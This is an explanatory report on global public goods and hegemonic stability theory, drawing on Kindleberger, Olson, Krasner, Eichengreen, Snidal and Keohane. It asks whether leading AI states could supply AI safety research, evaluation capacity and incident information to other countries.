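# Hegemonic provision of global public goods as a model for AI safety leadership

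## What is a global public good, and why would one powerful state pay for it?

Hegemonic stability theory, from the study of international relations, holds that international order is most stable when one dominant state, the hegemon, supplies or enforces it. In the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's version, the hegemon pays for things that every country uses, such as open markets and emergency loans. Participants in several international dialogues have recently begun describing the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) as something that all countries need and too few will pay for. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, looks at how far that description fits. If it does fit, the few states that lead in AI might do for safety what the hegemon did for trade. That depends on what kind of good AI safety is and who gains from it. Economists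 worked out most of the theory on both questions between the 1950s and the 1980s.

### Four kinds of good

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out people who do not pay. These two properties define four kinds of good, and Blomquist and colleagues give an international example of each. An oil reserve is a private good, both rival and excludable. A satellite network is a club good, because the operator can lock users out but one more user takes nothing from the others. Fish in the open ocean are a common-pool good, because nobody can keep fleets out but a fish caught by one fleet is gone for the rest. A stable climate is a public good, because no country uses it up or can keep others from benefiting.

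Public goods can be local, national or global. Chin (2021), in *What Are Global Public Goods?*, gives fireworks as an example of a local public good and national defence as a national one. A global public good extends to the whole world.

A good's excludability can change. Anyone with an aerial can pick up a television broadcast, but a cable company can sell the same programme to subscribers only. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* says that "Exclusion is merely a problem of technology, not of logic." *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, by Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, goes further and argues that publicness is mostly a social choice, and that societies have repeatedly moved goods between public and private. So a state that holds something non-rival, such as a formula or a test method, can often decide whether to make it a public good or a club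 good.

### Free-riding, and the state that pays anyway

Free-riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. With a public good the temptation is strong whatever others do, because if they have paid too little, one more contribution will not make the supply adequate, and if they have paid enough, the good is there anyway. A national government overcomes this by taxing everyone. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources commentary by the treaty economist Scott Barrett, starts from the lack of any such authority between countries. Writing just after the 2007 Bali climate conference, Barrett counted 192 states with no world government over them.

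Mancur Olson turned the problem into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes its central claim, that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Olson made exceptions for groups that are quite small and for groups that can use coercion or another special device to bring their members into line. States can do little to coerce one another, but there are not many of them, and some are far bigger than the rest.

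An example with invented numbers shows why size matters. Suppose a public good costs 10 and is worth a total of 30 to a group of ten states. If they gain equally, each gets 3. No state will spend 10 to get 3, so none buys the good, even though the group would come out 20 ahead.

Now keep the total at 30 and divide it unevenly, so that one large state gains 12 and the other nine gain 2 each. The large state pays the whole 10 by itself, because that still leaves it 2 ahead. The nine pay nothing and come out 2 ahead as well. The large state has carried the entire cost for 40 per cent of the benefit, and it did so without generosity and without anybody's agreement. Olson's name for such a group, in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it alone, is a privileged group. (Where no single member gains enough, a few may still do so together, and the smallest set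 that would is called a k-group.)

This is the simplest explanation of why one powerful state would pay, but a privileged group gets only as much of the good as its largest member finds worth paying for. Suppose a second unit costs 14 and would again yield 30 in all, 12 of it to the large state and 2 to each small one. No state will spend 14 to get back 12 or less, so the second unit isn't provided and the group forgoes a net gain of 16.

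Sharing the cost in proportion to each state's gain would solve this. The large state would pay 5.6 towards the second unit, each of the others would pay about 0.93, and all ten would be better off. But each small state would do even better if the others paid and it didn't.

Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea to AI, suggesting that great powers may supply safety as a by-product of pursuing their own interests, for instance by enforcing standards that mostly benefit themselves. They also warn that great powers that decide separately may race one another, which can reduce whatever good they supply. The arithmetic above does not account for this racing.

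### How allies share the bill

Olson's best-known test of this reasoning on actual states concerns the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). In the 1960s many observers thought the United States carried too much of the alliance's burden, and some attributed this to American virtue or to other countries' irresponsibility. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) tried to explain the uneven burden by national interest alone.

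In their model, each ally considers the defence that the others already provide, and buys more only while an extra unit is worth its price to that ally alone. Suppose there are two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, and Big Atlantis values defence more. Apart, each would buy some. Once they are allies, each benefits from the other's forces for free and so has a reason to cut its own. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the alliance's total falls to the amount it would have bought alone. That is still more than Little Atlantis would have paid for, so Little Atlantis buys none and Big Atlantis provides the whole amount.

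Little Atlantis pays nothing only in the extreme case. Free defence also makes a country richer in effect, and it will normally spend part of that gain on more defence. When the model includes this effect, Little Atlantis usually pays something, though less than its proportional share.

An ally's marginal rate of substitution (MRS) is the amount of other goods it would give up to get one more unit of defence, and the marginal cost (MC) is what that unit costs. Each contributing ally stops when its own MRS equals MC. Because one unit protects every ally at once, the alliance as a whole would do best to continue until MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MC. The second unit in the earlier example costs 14, which is more than the 12 it is worth to the ally that would buy it but less than the 30 it is worth to the whole alliance.

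Olson and Zeckhauser then used 1964 figures for fourteen NATO members to test whether the bigger economies spent a larger percentage of their national product on defence. On the whole they did. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between size and burden, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.49, significant at the 5 per cent level on a one-tailed test. Another set of figures, for 1960, gave a correlation of 0.635.

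The result comes from only fourteen countries and depends on a few of them. Recalculating the coefficient from the 1964 figures without the United States lowers it to about 0.36, too low to pass the same test. Leaving out Portugal instead raises it to about 0.73. Portugal was one of the smallest members but spent 7.7 per cent, second only to the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser's discussion suggests this was because Portugal was using troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, a national aim unrelated to NATO.

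Portugal's case points to a limit of the model. Armies give their owners private benefits as well as a share in the common defence, and the stronger the private benefits, the more each state will spend without prompting. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that some mutual suspicion among allies can leave an alliance with larger forces. Later economists built the point into a "joint product" model, and *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys it alongside the original. The joint product model also complicates the simple account of the hegemon, since a state that seems to be paying for everybody may be getting private benefits from the same spending.

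Outside defence the evidence is more mixed. Among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, those with larger economies tended to pay a larger share of their assessments, sometimes more than the full amount (a correlation of 0.40). For foreign aid, one set of figures showed the expected pattern strongly. The result from a second set, which covered only twelve countries, fell just short of statistical significance, and Olson and Zeckhauser left the question open.

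I think the most useful of their tests for anyone designing a shared scheme is the one on NATO's common pipelines and depots.

 

For infrastructure, the members had negotiated in advance what percentage of any new spending each would pay, so no ally could leave the others to pay for an addition. The pattern reversed, and countries with larger incomes tended to spend a smaller share of them on infrastructure (a correlation of −0.54). Norway contributed about seven times as large a share of its income as the United States did. The smaller members also had private reasons to pay, because the facilities stood in continental Europe and ended up in the hands of the host countries. Even so, the contrast suggests that the rule for sharing costs can matter as much as the size of the members.

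A large ally cannot easily negotiate a better deal. Its threat to stop contributing is hardly credible, since it values the common defence most and would lose most by carrying out the threat. It also has little to gain from bargaining, because a small ally that gives in adds only a little to the total. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that small states pay less because it is in their interest, and that lecturing them about fair shares is inappropriate and useless.

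### How efforts combine

Everything so far assumes that contributions add up, so that one country's tank is as good as another's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that contributions can also combine in other ways. Suppose three states put in efforts of 5, 2 and 1. With a summation good, the level all three states receive is the total, 8. With a best-shot good, it is the largest effort, 5. With a weakest-link good, it is the smallest effort, 1.

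Barrett's examples in Resources show what each rule requires of a powerful state. If an asteroid were on course to hit the Earth in 25 years, one successful deflection mission would save everyone, and Barrett thinks a single country would find it worthwhile to pay for it. Greenhouse gas emissions follow the summation rule. When he wrote, the United States and China were the two largest emitters, but neither caused more than a quarter of the problem, so neither could have solved it alone. If only a few countries acted, carbon-intensive industries would also tend to move to the others.

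Disease eradication is a weakest-link good, because it fails for every country if it fails in one. The last endemic case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would have survived if health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts. Barrett doubted that the same campaign could have succeeded after the Somali state collapsed in 1991, and he blamed the persistence of polio partly on trouble spots such as the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Once a rich state has eliminated a disease at home, spending more there does nothing for eradication, so it has to pay for, or press for, effort in the places least able to make it. Rich countries had a selfish reason to want smallpox gone, because the vaccine was costly and dangerous and eradication let them stop using it.

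Hirshleifer and Barrett seem to disagree about best-shot goods. Hirshleifer found that voluntary supply falls further short of the ideal under the best-shot rule than in the summation case, and less far short under the weakest-link rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a state that reduces its effort lowers the level for itself too, so it cannot free-ride. Under the best-shot rule, only the best effort counts, so the other states may as well do nothing. Yet Barrett treats asteroid defense, a best-shot good, as the easy case.

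Both can be right, because the asteroid threatens each large country with a loss far greater than the cost of the mission. Few goods are worth so much more to each large country than they cost. If the good in the earlier example were a best-shot good and the ten states gained 3 each, no state would supply it. The presence of two rich states can also cause delay. Suppose two of the ten would each gain 12 from a good that costs 10. Either would pay if it were sure that the other would not, but each would rather gain the 12 without paying, and both may wait too long.

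Some laboratory evidence supports Hirshleifer's ordering. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), participants chose their contributions in sequence under all three rules. Free-riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts. It is unclear how far these results apply to governments.

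Barrett's fuller classification, which AI Impacts (2016) set out in a table, has two more classes. One is mutual restraint, where countries supply the good by not doing something, such as acquiring nuclear weapons. The other is coordination, where they all need to do the same thing. The table also lists knowledge among the goods that depend on a single best effort.

### The leading AI states and three goods

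The leading AI states are those where developers build the most capable AI systems, at present chiefly the United States and China. Most other countries mainly use systems built elsewhere. This report considers three goods that the leading states could provide to the others. Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and do no serious harm. Evaluation capacity is the staff, tools, computing power and model access a country needs to test what a system can do and how it fails. Incident information consists of reports of harmful or dangerous events and near misses involving AI systems, with their causes.

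## What does hegemonic stability theory claim?

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), Kindleberger asked why the Depression was so deep and long. He blamed the lack of a country to stabilise the world economy. Britain had done so until 1913, but after the First World War it no longer had the resources. The United States had the resources but did not use them. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his verdict that in 1929 "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". The political scientist Joseph Nye later called this kind of gap between an old leader and a new one the Kindleberger trap.

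The book focuses on the banking crisis of 1931, which began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, and spread to Berlin, then to London and New York. German banks held deposits in Vienna, and London merchant banks had lent to German banks and firms to finance trade. Fear also spread, because after a big Viennese bank failed, investors could not tell which banks elsewhere had the same problems. A government that rescued Vienna would have paid the full cost, while other countries would have received much of the benefit.

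Kindleberger also saw a longer pattern, which the political economist Benjamin Cohen describes in *A Really Big Question* (2008). The world economy was fairly stable under the British-led gold standard of the late nineteenth century, and again under the American-led Bretton Woods system, which tied currencies to the dollar after the Second World War. Between those periods, no country led and the world economy broke down. Cohen thinks Kindleberger's own experience shaped his view as much as this pattern did. Kindleberger had lived through the Depression, and in 1947 he helped draft the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for sixteen European countries. Three periods are not many to base a general theory on, so a good deal depends on whether the mechanism is convincing.

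### What the stabiliser does

The Independent Institute, an American research organisation, quotes Kindleberger's view that markets usually work but occasionally break down and then need government intervention. The stabiliser intervenes when the breakdown crosses borders. His 1973 book gave the stabiliser three functions.

The hegemon keeps its market open to distress goods, which producers must sell at almost any price because they need cash and their usual buyers have gone. If one large market stays open in a slump, foreign producers still earn something, and their countries can keep paying debts and buying imports. If every country shuts out the goods to protect its own producers, prices fall further and the exporting countries buy less from everyone else. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930 instead of keeping its market open.

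It also lends abroad steadily over the long term, and preferably countercyclically, lending more when business is slack. A country might borrow to build railways and repay the loans from its grain exports. If foreign lending stops just as a slump cuts its grain income, it has to default or slash its imports, either of which spreads the slump to other countries. New loans would let it avoid both. Private lenders often do the opposite. American lending to Europe fell away in 1928, when the stock market boom drew money to New York.

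Emergency credit is for crises that move faster. A bank can own sound loans that mature in three months and still fail this week if its depositors all want cash. A lender can give the bank cash at once by discounting those loans, which means buying them before they fall due for a little less than their face value. The run may stop when depositors see that the bank can pay. Inside a country, the central bank does this. Between countries, according to Kindleberger and Bernstein (2000), in *The International Lender of Last Resort*, the money has tended to come from the world's leading financial centre, often with help from others. Aliber and Kindleberger (2015), in a later version of that chapter with the same title, explain why other countries should care. A temporary dip in a country's export earnings lowers its currency, which pushes prices down in its trading partners. A loan can tide the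 country over before this happens. The modern instrument is the swap line, in which the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supplies dollars to other central banks in exchange for their own currencies. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Charles Kindleberger the Dollar System and Financial Crises* treats these lines as crucial since the crisis of 2007–2009.

In the book's revised edition of 1986, Kindleberger added two functions, policing a fairly stable system of exchange rates and coordinating countries' economic policies. A country that devalues in a slump makes its exports cheaper and takes sales from its neighbours, which gives them a reason to devalue too. Once they all have, none has gained an advantage, and traders no longer know what any currency will be worth. Similarly, when one government spends more to revive its economy while others cut back, much of the money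 leaves the country to pay for imports, and the government may run short of reserves and give up. If governments expand together, each one's extra imports are another's extra exports, and a leader can get them to act at the same time.

Nineteenth-century Britain supplied most of this without planning to. According to Basis Point Insight's *Prepare For The Global Euro*, British free trade provided the market, the City of London provided the countercyclical capital, and the rules of the gold standard helped coordinate policies and exchange rates.

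Kindleberger treated the resulting stability as a public good. Small and medium-sized countries would free-ride on it, so he thought the world needed "a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

### Leadership and dominance

Kindleberger's stabiliser is a leader, a country prepared "to take on an undue share of the burdens of the system". It also sets standards of conduct and tries to get others to follow them. His 1981 article *Dominance and Leadership in the International Economy* distinguishes leadership from dominance. One country dominates another when the weaker has to take account of whatever the stronger does, while the stronger can ignore the weaker. A leader persuades others to follow a course that may not suit their short-run interest.

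Leadership and dominance both depend on size, so the same country can do either. A large importer is using its dominance if it raises tariffs in a slump and leaves small exporters to cope, but it is leading if it keeps its market open over its own producers' objections. Kindleberger thought the world was in more danger from a shortage of leaders and a surplus of free riders than from too much power. He was uncomfortable with the word "hegemony", which suggested force to him, although *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* points out that its Greek root means "to lead".

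It is harder to explain why a country would accept an undue share of the costs. *International Public Good without International Government*, Kindleberger's (1986) presidential address to the American Economic Association, describes a leading power that bears the short-run costs because it expects to gain in the long run or because it gains prestige. Such a leader acts out of self-interest, so leadership is closer to dominance than the two words suggest.

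### The hegemon's own power and income

Two American political scientists, Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin, accepted Kindleberger's history but attributed a different motive to the United States. In a later interview that Cohen quotes, Gilpin said that Kindleberger saw the United States as pursuing cosmopolitan goals, whereas he and Krasner saw it as pursuing an open economy in its own national interest.

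Krasner's 1976 article *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* assumes that states try to maximise their own national goals. As Webb and Krasner (1989) summarise the argument in *Hegemonic stability theory*, open trade raises the hegemon's income, growth and political power without seriously disturbing its society, so the hegemon wants it. It also has the economic and military means to entice or compel others to join. Trade should therefore open up while a hegemon is rising and close as it declines.

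This version takes account of relative gains, which Kindleberger's leaves out. Suppose open trade would make one country richer by 10 and its military rival richer by 4. Both would gain, but the rival may still refuse because the other country could turn its larger gain into weapons. A state far ahead of all others can worry less about such gaps, so it can promote open trade without risking its security. Some apparent generosity also looks different once relative gains are considered. After 1945 the United States let Western Europe and Japan keep trade barriers that it could have contested. Krasner argued that it did so to keep those countries within its sphere of influence during the conflict with the Soviet Union.

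In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Gilpin made the argument into a theory of change. He held that the most powerful members of a system shape its rules to suit themselves. As power shifts, rising states try to rewrite the rules for as long as they expect the benefits to exceed the costs, so the order lasts only until a strong enough challenger appears. In *The Political Economy of International Relations*, Gilpin (1987) linked the great eras of economic interdependence to British supremacy in the nineteenth century and American supremacy after the Second World War, and found that trade conflicts increased as each declined. Besides hegemony, he listed the rate of economic growth and the similarity of countries' industries among the factors that determine whether trade improves or worsens their relations.

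Robert Keohane, another American political scientist and a critic of the theory, named it hegemonic stability theory in a 1980 paper. In his summary, dominance by a single country is the condition most favourable to strong international regimes, meaning sets of fairly precise rules that states mostly obey. The rules should therefore weaken as the dominant country declines, and all three founders expected this to happen to the American-led order from the 1970s onwards.

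### Who pays and who gains

By the mid-1980s, scholars were using "hegemonic stability theory" to refer to two rather different claims, which Snidal (1985) separated into a benevolent and a coercive version in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*. In the benevolent version, the hegemon pays for the public good itself and everyone gains. In the coercive version, it makes others pay and may take most or all of the benefit.

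The earlier example of ten states shows how much this matters. The good cost 10, and was worth 12 to the large state and 2 to each of the nine small ones, so the total gain from providing it is 20 however the states divide it. A benevolent hegemon pays the 10 itself and ends up 2 ahead, as does each small state. If the hegemon instead charges each small state 1.5, it collects 13.5, spends 10 and ends up 15.5 ahead, while each small state is still 0.5 better off than without the good. If it can extract 2.5 from each, it ends up 24.5 ahead, and each small state is 0.5 worse off than without the good.

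Coercion can also increase the supply. The benevolent hegemon would not buy the second unit, which costs 14 and is worth only 12 to it. A hegemon that could charge each small state 1 for that unit would collect 9, pay the remaining 5 and come out 7 ahead. Each small state would also gain 1. National governments do the same with taxes, and this is the best argument for some coercion. However, a state strong enough to collect a fair charge can usually impose an unfair one too.

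The two versions therefore predict different behaviour from small states. Under a benevolent hegemon, they free-ride, complain little and want it to stay. Under a coercive one, they contribute reluctantly, look for ways out and may welcome its decline. The clearest test is whether the hegemon punishes a state that refuses to contribute, as a coercive one would, or tolerates it.

Even that test can mislead. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, modelled two countries that share a system of fixed exchange rates. The smaller country, which produces a share *s* of world output, can take sales worth *g* from the larger one by devaluing. Each devaluation also damages monetary stability, at a total cost *c* that the two countries bear in proportion to their size. The small country gains from devaluing if *g* is greater than *sc* and the large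 country does not retaliate. Retaliation would win back *g* for the large country but cost it a further (1 − *s*)*c*, so it retaliates only if *g* is greater than (1 − *s*)*c*.

When the countries are equal, the two thresholds are the same. Any devaluation worth making would provoke retaliation, so neither country devalues. With a hegemon the thresholds differ, and the small country can gain by devaluing without provoking retaliation. Suppose *c* is 10, *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 3. If the small country devalues, it gains 3 in sales and loses 1 in stability, for a net gain of 2. The large country loses 3 in sales and 9 in stability, a total of 12. Retaliating would raise its loss to 18, so it does nothing, though an observer might mistake this self-interested restraint for benevolence.

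In this model, a hegemon supports the system by not defecting, but its threats against small defectors are not credible, much like a large ally's threat to stop paying for the common defence. This result assumes a single round and only one way to punish defectors. A hegemon that expected more defections might punish the first one as a warning, and Eichengreen notes that it might use military or diplomatic sanctions.

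### The conditions

The theory works only if the good is truly public, one state is large enough to gain from paying for it and is willing to do so, the other states accept its lead, and the states have no other way to act together.

Snidal observed that both versions assume a public good, so they fit fewer cases. Several of Kindleberger's own examples fit badly because countries can be excluded from them. A government can admit one country's goods and shut out another's, and a central bank chooses who gets a swap line. The hegemon cannot so easily exclude countries from the economic stability that follows when these measures work. Where it can exclude countries that don't contribute, the good is a club good, and the free-riding that makes a hegemon necessary mostly disappears.

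A hegemon's size is hard to define. Eichengreen compares a hegemon to a dominant firm, defining it as a country whose power to influence prices and quantities significantly exceeds that of every rival. Different measures of size can also differ widely, as Webb and Krasner's figures show. The American share of the output of the industrial democracies in the OECD fell from 57.7 per cent in 1953 to 40.4 per cent in 1970, then barely changed through 1986. Its share of world monetary reserves fell much further, from 50.1 per cent in 1950 to 15.5 per cent in 1970, although this constrained the United States less than it would have constrained other countries, because foreigners were willing to hold the money it issued. The theory is difficult to refute because there is no agreed threshold for hegemony. Krasner dated serious American decline from as early as 1960, Gilpin from some time after the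 mid-1960s, and Kindleberger thought American hegemony had ended between 1963 and 1971.

In 1929 the United States was large enough to act as hegemon but not willing to. Eichengreen and DeLong say that it did not yet realise that stability required it to take on the role, while Cohen attributes its reluctance to politics. If either is right, a state can misjudge its interests or fail to act on them, which is awkward for Krasner and Gilpin, who derive a hegemon's behaviour from its interests. Eichengreen also concluded from the monetary record that a hegemon's willingness to stabilise the system tends to undermine its capacity to keep doing so.

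Acceptance is the condition the founders discussed least. Gilpin thought that weaker states accept the rules partly because of the strong state's power and partly because the system brings them growth. In 2012, during the euro crisis, Eichengreen and DeLong described a case in which these reasons were not enough. Germany was the obvious candidate to stabilise Europe, but its history made it reluctant to assert itself and made its partners, including those that most needed help, reluctant to let it.

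Critics attacked the last condition most directly. Several states can form a k-group and provide the good together, each contributing on condition that the others do. Snidal's formal models even suggest that a hegemon's decline can leave everyone with a better and more fairly shared outcome. This could happen, for example, if middle-sized states that contributed nothing while the hegemon provided the good find that it now fails without them and start contributing.

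Kindleberger never quite ruled out alternatives. His 1973 book lists three hopeful futures: renewed American leadership, European leadership, and international institutions with real authority over states. He found the institutions the most attractive and perhaps the least likely. His hopes rose again after the 1985 Plaza Accord, in which five rich countries agreed to bring down the dollar, but little came of them. Mehrling (2022), in *Leadership*, reports that he eventually put his hopes in muddling through.

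## Does international order need a dominant state?

Kindleberger built his theory mainly on one disaster. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, tested a version of it on a century and a half of trade. He wanted to explain why the world has swung between open and closed trade, even though standard economic theory implies that free trade would make it richest. He thought stupidity was an uninteresting explanation, so he looked for goals policymakers had besides income.

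He took states' other goals to be growth, political power and social stability. How trade affects these goals depends on a country's size and level of development. Opening up exposes an economy to price changes abroad. The disruption is worst in small, poor countries, which trade a large share of what they produce and whose workers have trouble moving into new industries. A large, advanced country suffers less. It would also lose less if trade stopped, so it can threaten to close its market to get its way on other matters.

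From these interests Krasner estimated how likely open trade would be under different distributions of power.

| Sizes of states | Similar levels of development | Unequal levels of development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All small | Moderate to high | Moderate |
| All large | Low to moderate | Low |
| One far larger than the rest | High | Moderate to high |

Even in theory, Krasner did not think open trade required a hegemon. Small, advanced states could trade openly without one, because they all need trade and none has much power over the others. He suspected they might still fail, because they would lack a currency that everybody trusted.

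### The trade record

Krasner counted a period as one of growing openness if tariffs were falling, trade was rising as a share of national income, and advanced countries were doing less of their trade inside blocs with poorer ones. He then compared changes in openness over six periods, from 1820 to the 1970s, with the leading states' income and shares of world trade and investment.

Three of the six periods fit. Britain was rising between 1820 and 1879, and tariffs fell across Europe. Its lead shrank between 1879 and 1900, and Germany, France and others raised their tariffs. From 1945 to 1960 the United States dominated and tariffs fell. The other three periods fit badly. Trade became more open between 1900 and 1913, although Britain was still losing ground. Trade became less open between the wars, although the United States by then had by far the largest economy. After 1960 American power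 was declining, but trade stayed open.

Krasner's explanation was that earlier policies in both Britain and the United States had strengthened particular domestic groups, which then stopped the government from changing course. This is plausible, but it weakens the theory considerably. If domestic groups can hold a state to the wrong policy for decades, we cannot predict from the state's power when trade will open or close.

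Matching dates also doesn't explain how the hegemon brings about openness. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, complained that the theory's supporters had drawn no implications about this process. He found that the behaviour of Britain, the standard example, was generally inconsistent with the theory. Krasner's own history supports this finding. Britain kept to free trade through the 1880s while its neighbours raised tariffs, so it was not threatening to close its market to them.

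McKeown instead proposed a "political business cycle", broadly the idea that producers press harder for protection in bad times, so tariffs follow the economy. That would fit the late 1870s, when Europe turned back to tariffs during a long slump. Britain was also moving towards free trade before it became dominant. It began to do so in the 1780s, when several powers were roughly matched, after the Earl of Shelburne took up Adam Smith's ideas.

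Stein (1984), in *The hegemon's dilemma*, gave the hegemon a still smaller role. Trade among the major states opened through tariff bargains, which the hegemon could not make alone. In both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, it secured agreements by making concessions, even letting other countries discriminate against its goods.

### Three monetary systems

International monetary systems provide a separate test. Eichengreen compared the classical gold standard, under which countries exchanged their money for gold at a fixed rate, with its weaker successor between the wars and with Bretton Woods. He asked whether the leading country's economic power explained how each system began and worked, and why it ended.

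Britain officially adopted the gold standard in 1821, but few other countries followed for half a century. More joined after 1870, when silver discoveries in Nevada and elsewhere threatened rapid inflation wherever governments still coined silver. The London price of silver fell by 15 per cent between 1871 and 1881. Britain's example and its capital market made gold more attractive, but the threat of inflation from silver prompted the switch.

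The next system owed more to British design, even though Britain was weaker by then. At a conference in Genoa in 1922, to which the United States sent no official delegation, Britain proposed that central banks hold foreign currency alongside gold so that they would need less gold. Many countries then did so on their own. Eichengreen took this as a sign that planning and effort can partly substitute for economic power.

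The founding of Bretton Woods is the best case for the theory. The British plan, largely the work of John Maynard Keynes, could have left the United States financing up to $23 billion of other countries' purchases. The American plan capped its contribution at $2 billion, and the final figure was $2.75 billion. Yet Britain, worn out by the war and dependent on American capital, won two rules it badly wanted, which let countries devalue when their payments were fundamentally out of balance and keep capital controls.

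Once the gold standard was running, the Bank of England had unusual influence. When it raised its interest rate, money flowed to London, and other central banks adjusted to match. Eichengreen thought this worked because central banks already agreed that protecting their gold came first, and London's rate gave them a common signal to follow. The other European centres also protected themselves by drawing funds from poorer countries, where most of the currency crises happened. He called this a collective hegemony of the European centre over the rest.

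Between the wars no central bank could lead the others in setting interest rates. Each tried to attract gold by raising its rate above the others', which slowed business everywhere. By the end of 1932 France and the United States held nearly 63 per cent of the world's monetary gold. Eichengreen considered this the strongest evidence that a hegemon matters. However, governments' priorities had also changed. With unemployment high and socialist parties growing, central banks were less willing to sacrifice jobs to defend the exchange rate, and a hegemon would have faced that problem too.

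The history of crisis lending fits poorly with Kindleberger's view that one country had to do it. In the financial crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907, the Bank of England would have been a borrower. In 1931 Britain borrowed $650 million from a coalition of creditors in New York and Paris but still had to abandon the gold standard. In the 1960s the rich countries of the Group of Ten carried out the rescues together. Eichengreen found one clear period, just after the Second World War, when a single country was far enough ahead to do this alone.

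Even then, the arrangement weakened the United States. World trade was growing faster than the supply of gold, so other countries held more and more dollars, which the United States had promised to exchange for gold at $35 an ounce. From 1965 foreign governments held dollar claims worth more than America's gold. When the pressure became acute in 1967, a pool of the United States and other governments sold $3 billion of gold, $2.2 billion of it American, to defend the official price. Eichengreen concluded that all three systems depended on collaboration, and that it would be unwise to base a new one on a dominance that does not last.

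### Trade after American dominance

The founders of hegemonic stability theory predicted that the open economy would decay as American power declined. By the late 1980s it was possible to test this prediction, and Webb and Krasner did so. Krasner was one of the founders, so he was testing a prediction he had helped make.

The prediction had not come true. Trade was a larger share of national output in 1987 than in 1970 in all seven of the largest industrial economies. In the 1960s the volume of world trade grew by about 1.45 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in output, and in 1980–87 the figure was still 1.38. Net international bank credit rose from $122 billion in 1972 to $1,485 billion in 1985, unadjusted for inflation, while governments relaxed their controls on capital.

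Some evidence went the other way. Quotas and other non-tariff barriers covered 20 per cent of the manufactured goods that rich countries consumed in 1980 and 30 per cent in 1983. Webb and Krasner had no comparable figures for the 1950s and 1960s, so they could not say whether protection as a whole had increased. Exchange rates were less stable and growth was slower than before. The 1973 oil shock resulted partly from American decline, since the United States no longer had enough spare oil production to break an embargo.

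Webb and Krasner concluded that if hegemonic stability theory means stability is possible only under a hegemon, and the United States no longer was one, the theory is wrong. A defender can deny that the United States had stopped being a hegemon, or say that trade takes years to respond to a change in power, but Webb and Krasner noted that nobody had worked out how long the delay should be. Their preferred defence is that the countries that opened their economies to one another most were all American allies, and allies need not worry much about each other's relative gains. Over the same years, the United States restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, at a cost to its own exporters. On this account, the alliance system explains much of the openness, and American dominance matters because it held the alliance together.

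### How a few states can pay

The theory also assumes that states cannot act together, and Snidal thought this assumption was likely to fail.

Suppose a good costs 10 and is worth 5 to each of three states. None will buy it alone. If they split the cost, each pays 3.33 and gains 1.67. Any two of them could only break even, so three is the smallest number that gains, which makes them a k-group. If one refuses to pay, the other two have no reason to continue, and the state that refused loses its 1.67. A state in this position can credibly threaten to stop paying, which the largest ally in NATO could not do.

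If a fourth state also gains 5, any three can supply the good. The one that stays out gets 5 without paying, while the others get 1.67 each, so every state has a reason not to pay. If the fourth state gained 12 instead, it would buy the good alone, and the other three could stop paying.

Snidal therefore treated hegemonic stability as a special case of cooperation. The smallest possible k-group has two members, and Webb and Krasner cite political scientist David Lake's argument that two dominant states can be enough to sustain cooperation.

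### Repeated dealings

A k-group still needs its members to keep their word. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that they can, even with no dominant state to make them, because they will have to deal with one another again.

Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both keep a trade agreement. If one breaks it, that country gains 5 that year, but the other then stops keeping it too, and both gain 1 a year from then on. Let *d* be the weight a country gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and breaking it is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so keeping it is at least as good if *d* is 0.5 or more.

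Suppose instead that cheating takes two years to detect. The cheat collects 5 twice, so the agreement holds only if *d* is at least 0.71. A government with a *d* of 0.6 would keep the agreement if cheating were detected quickly, but break it if detection took two years. In Keohane's account, much of the purpose of international institutions is to make clear what counts as a breach, collect information about who has committed one, and save governments from negotiating every dispute afresh.

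The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, had no enforcement powers. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) argue in *Choosing How to Cooperate* that it helped simply by making expectations clear.

The hegemon still has a role in this account. Keohane accepted that American dominance partly explains the cooperation of the 1950s and 1960s, and he thought a hegemon supplies institutions that others can keep using after it declines. Repetition also makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. In the example above, two countries that both expect cheating will both cheat forever, and neither can do better by changing course alone, so something else has to lead them to expect cooperation.

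### What Gowa defended

By 1989 critics had attacked hegemonic stability theory's premises that a hegemon wants free trade, that free trade is a public good, and that a group needs one dominant member to supply it. The political scientist Joanne Gowa thought the critics had overstated their case.

John Conybeare argued that a hegemon may have the strongest incentive of any country to exploit weaker ones. A very large importer can use a tariff to push down the price that foreigners receive, so it may do better with tariffs than without them. Gowa replied that a hegemon thinking about the long run might hold back to protect its reputation.

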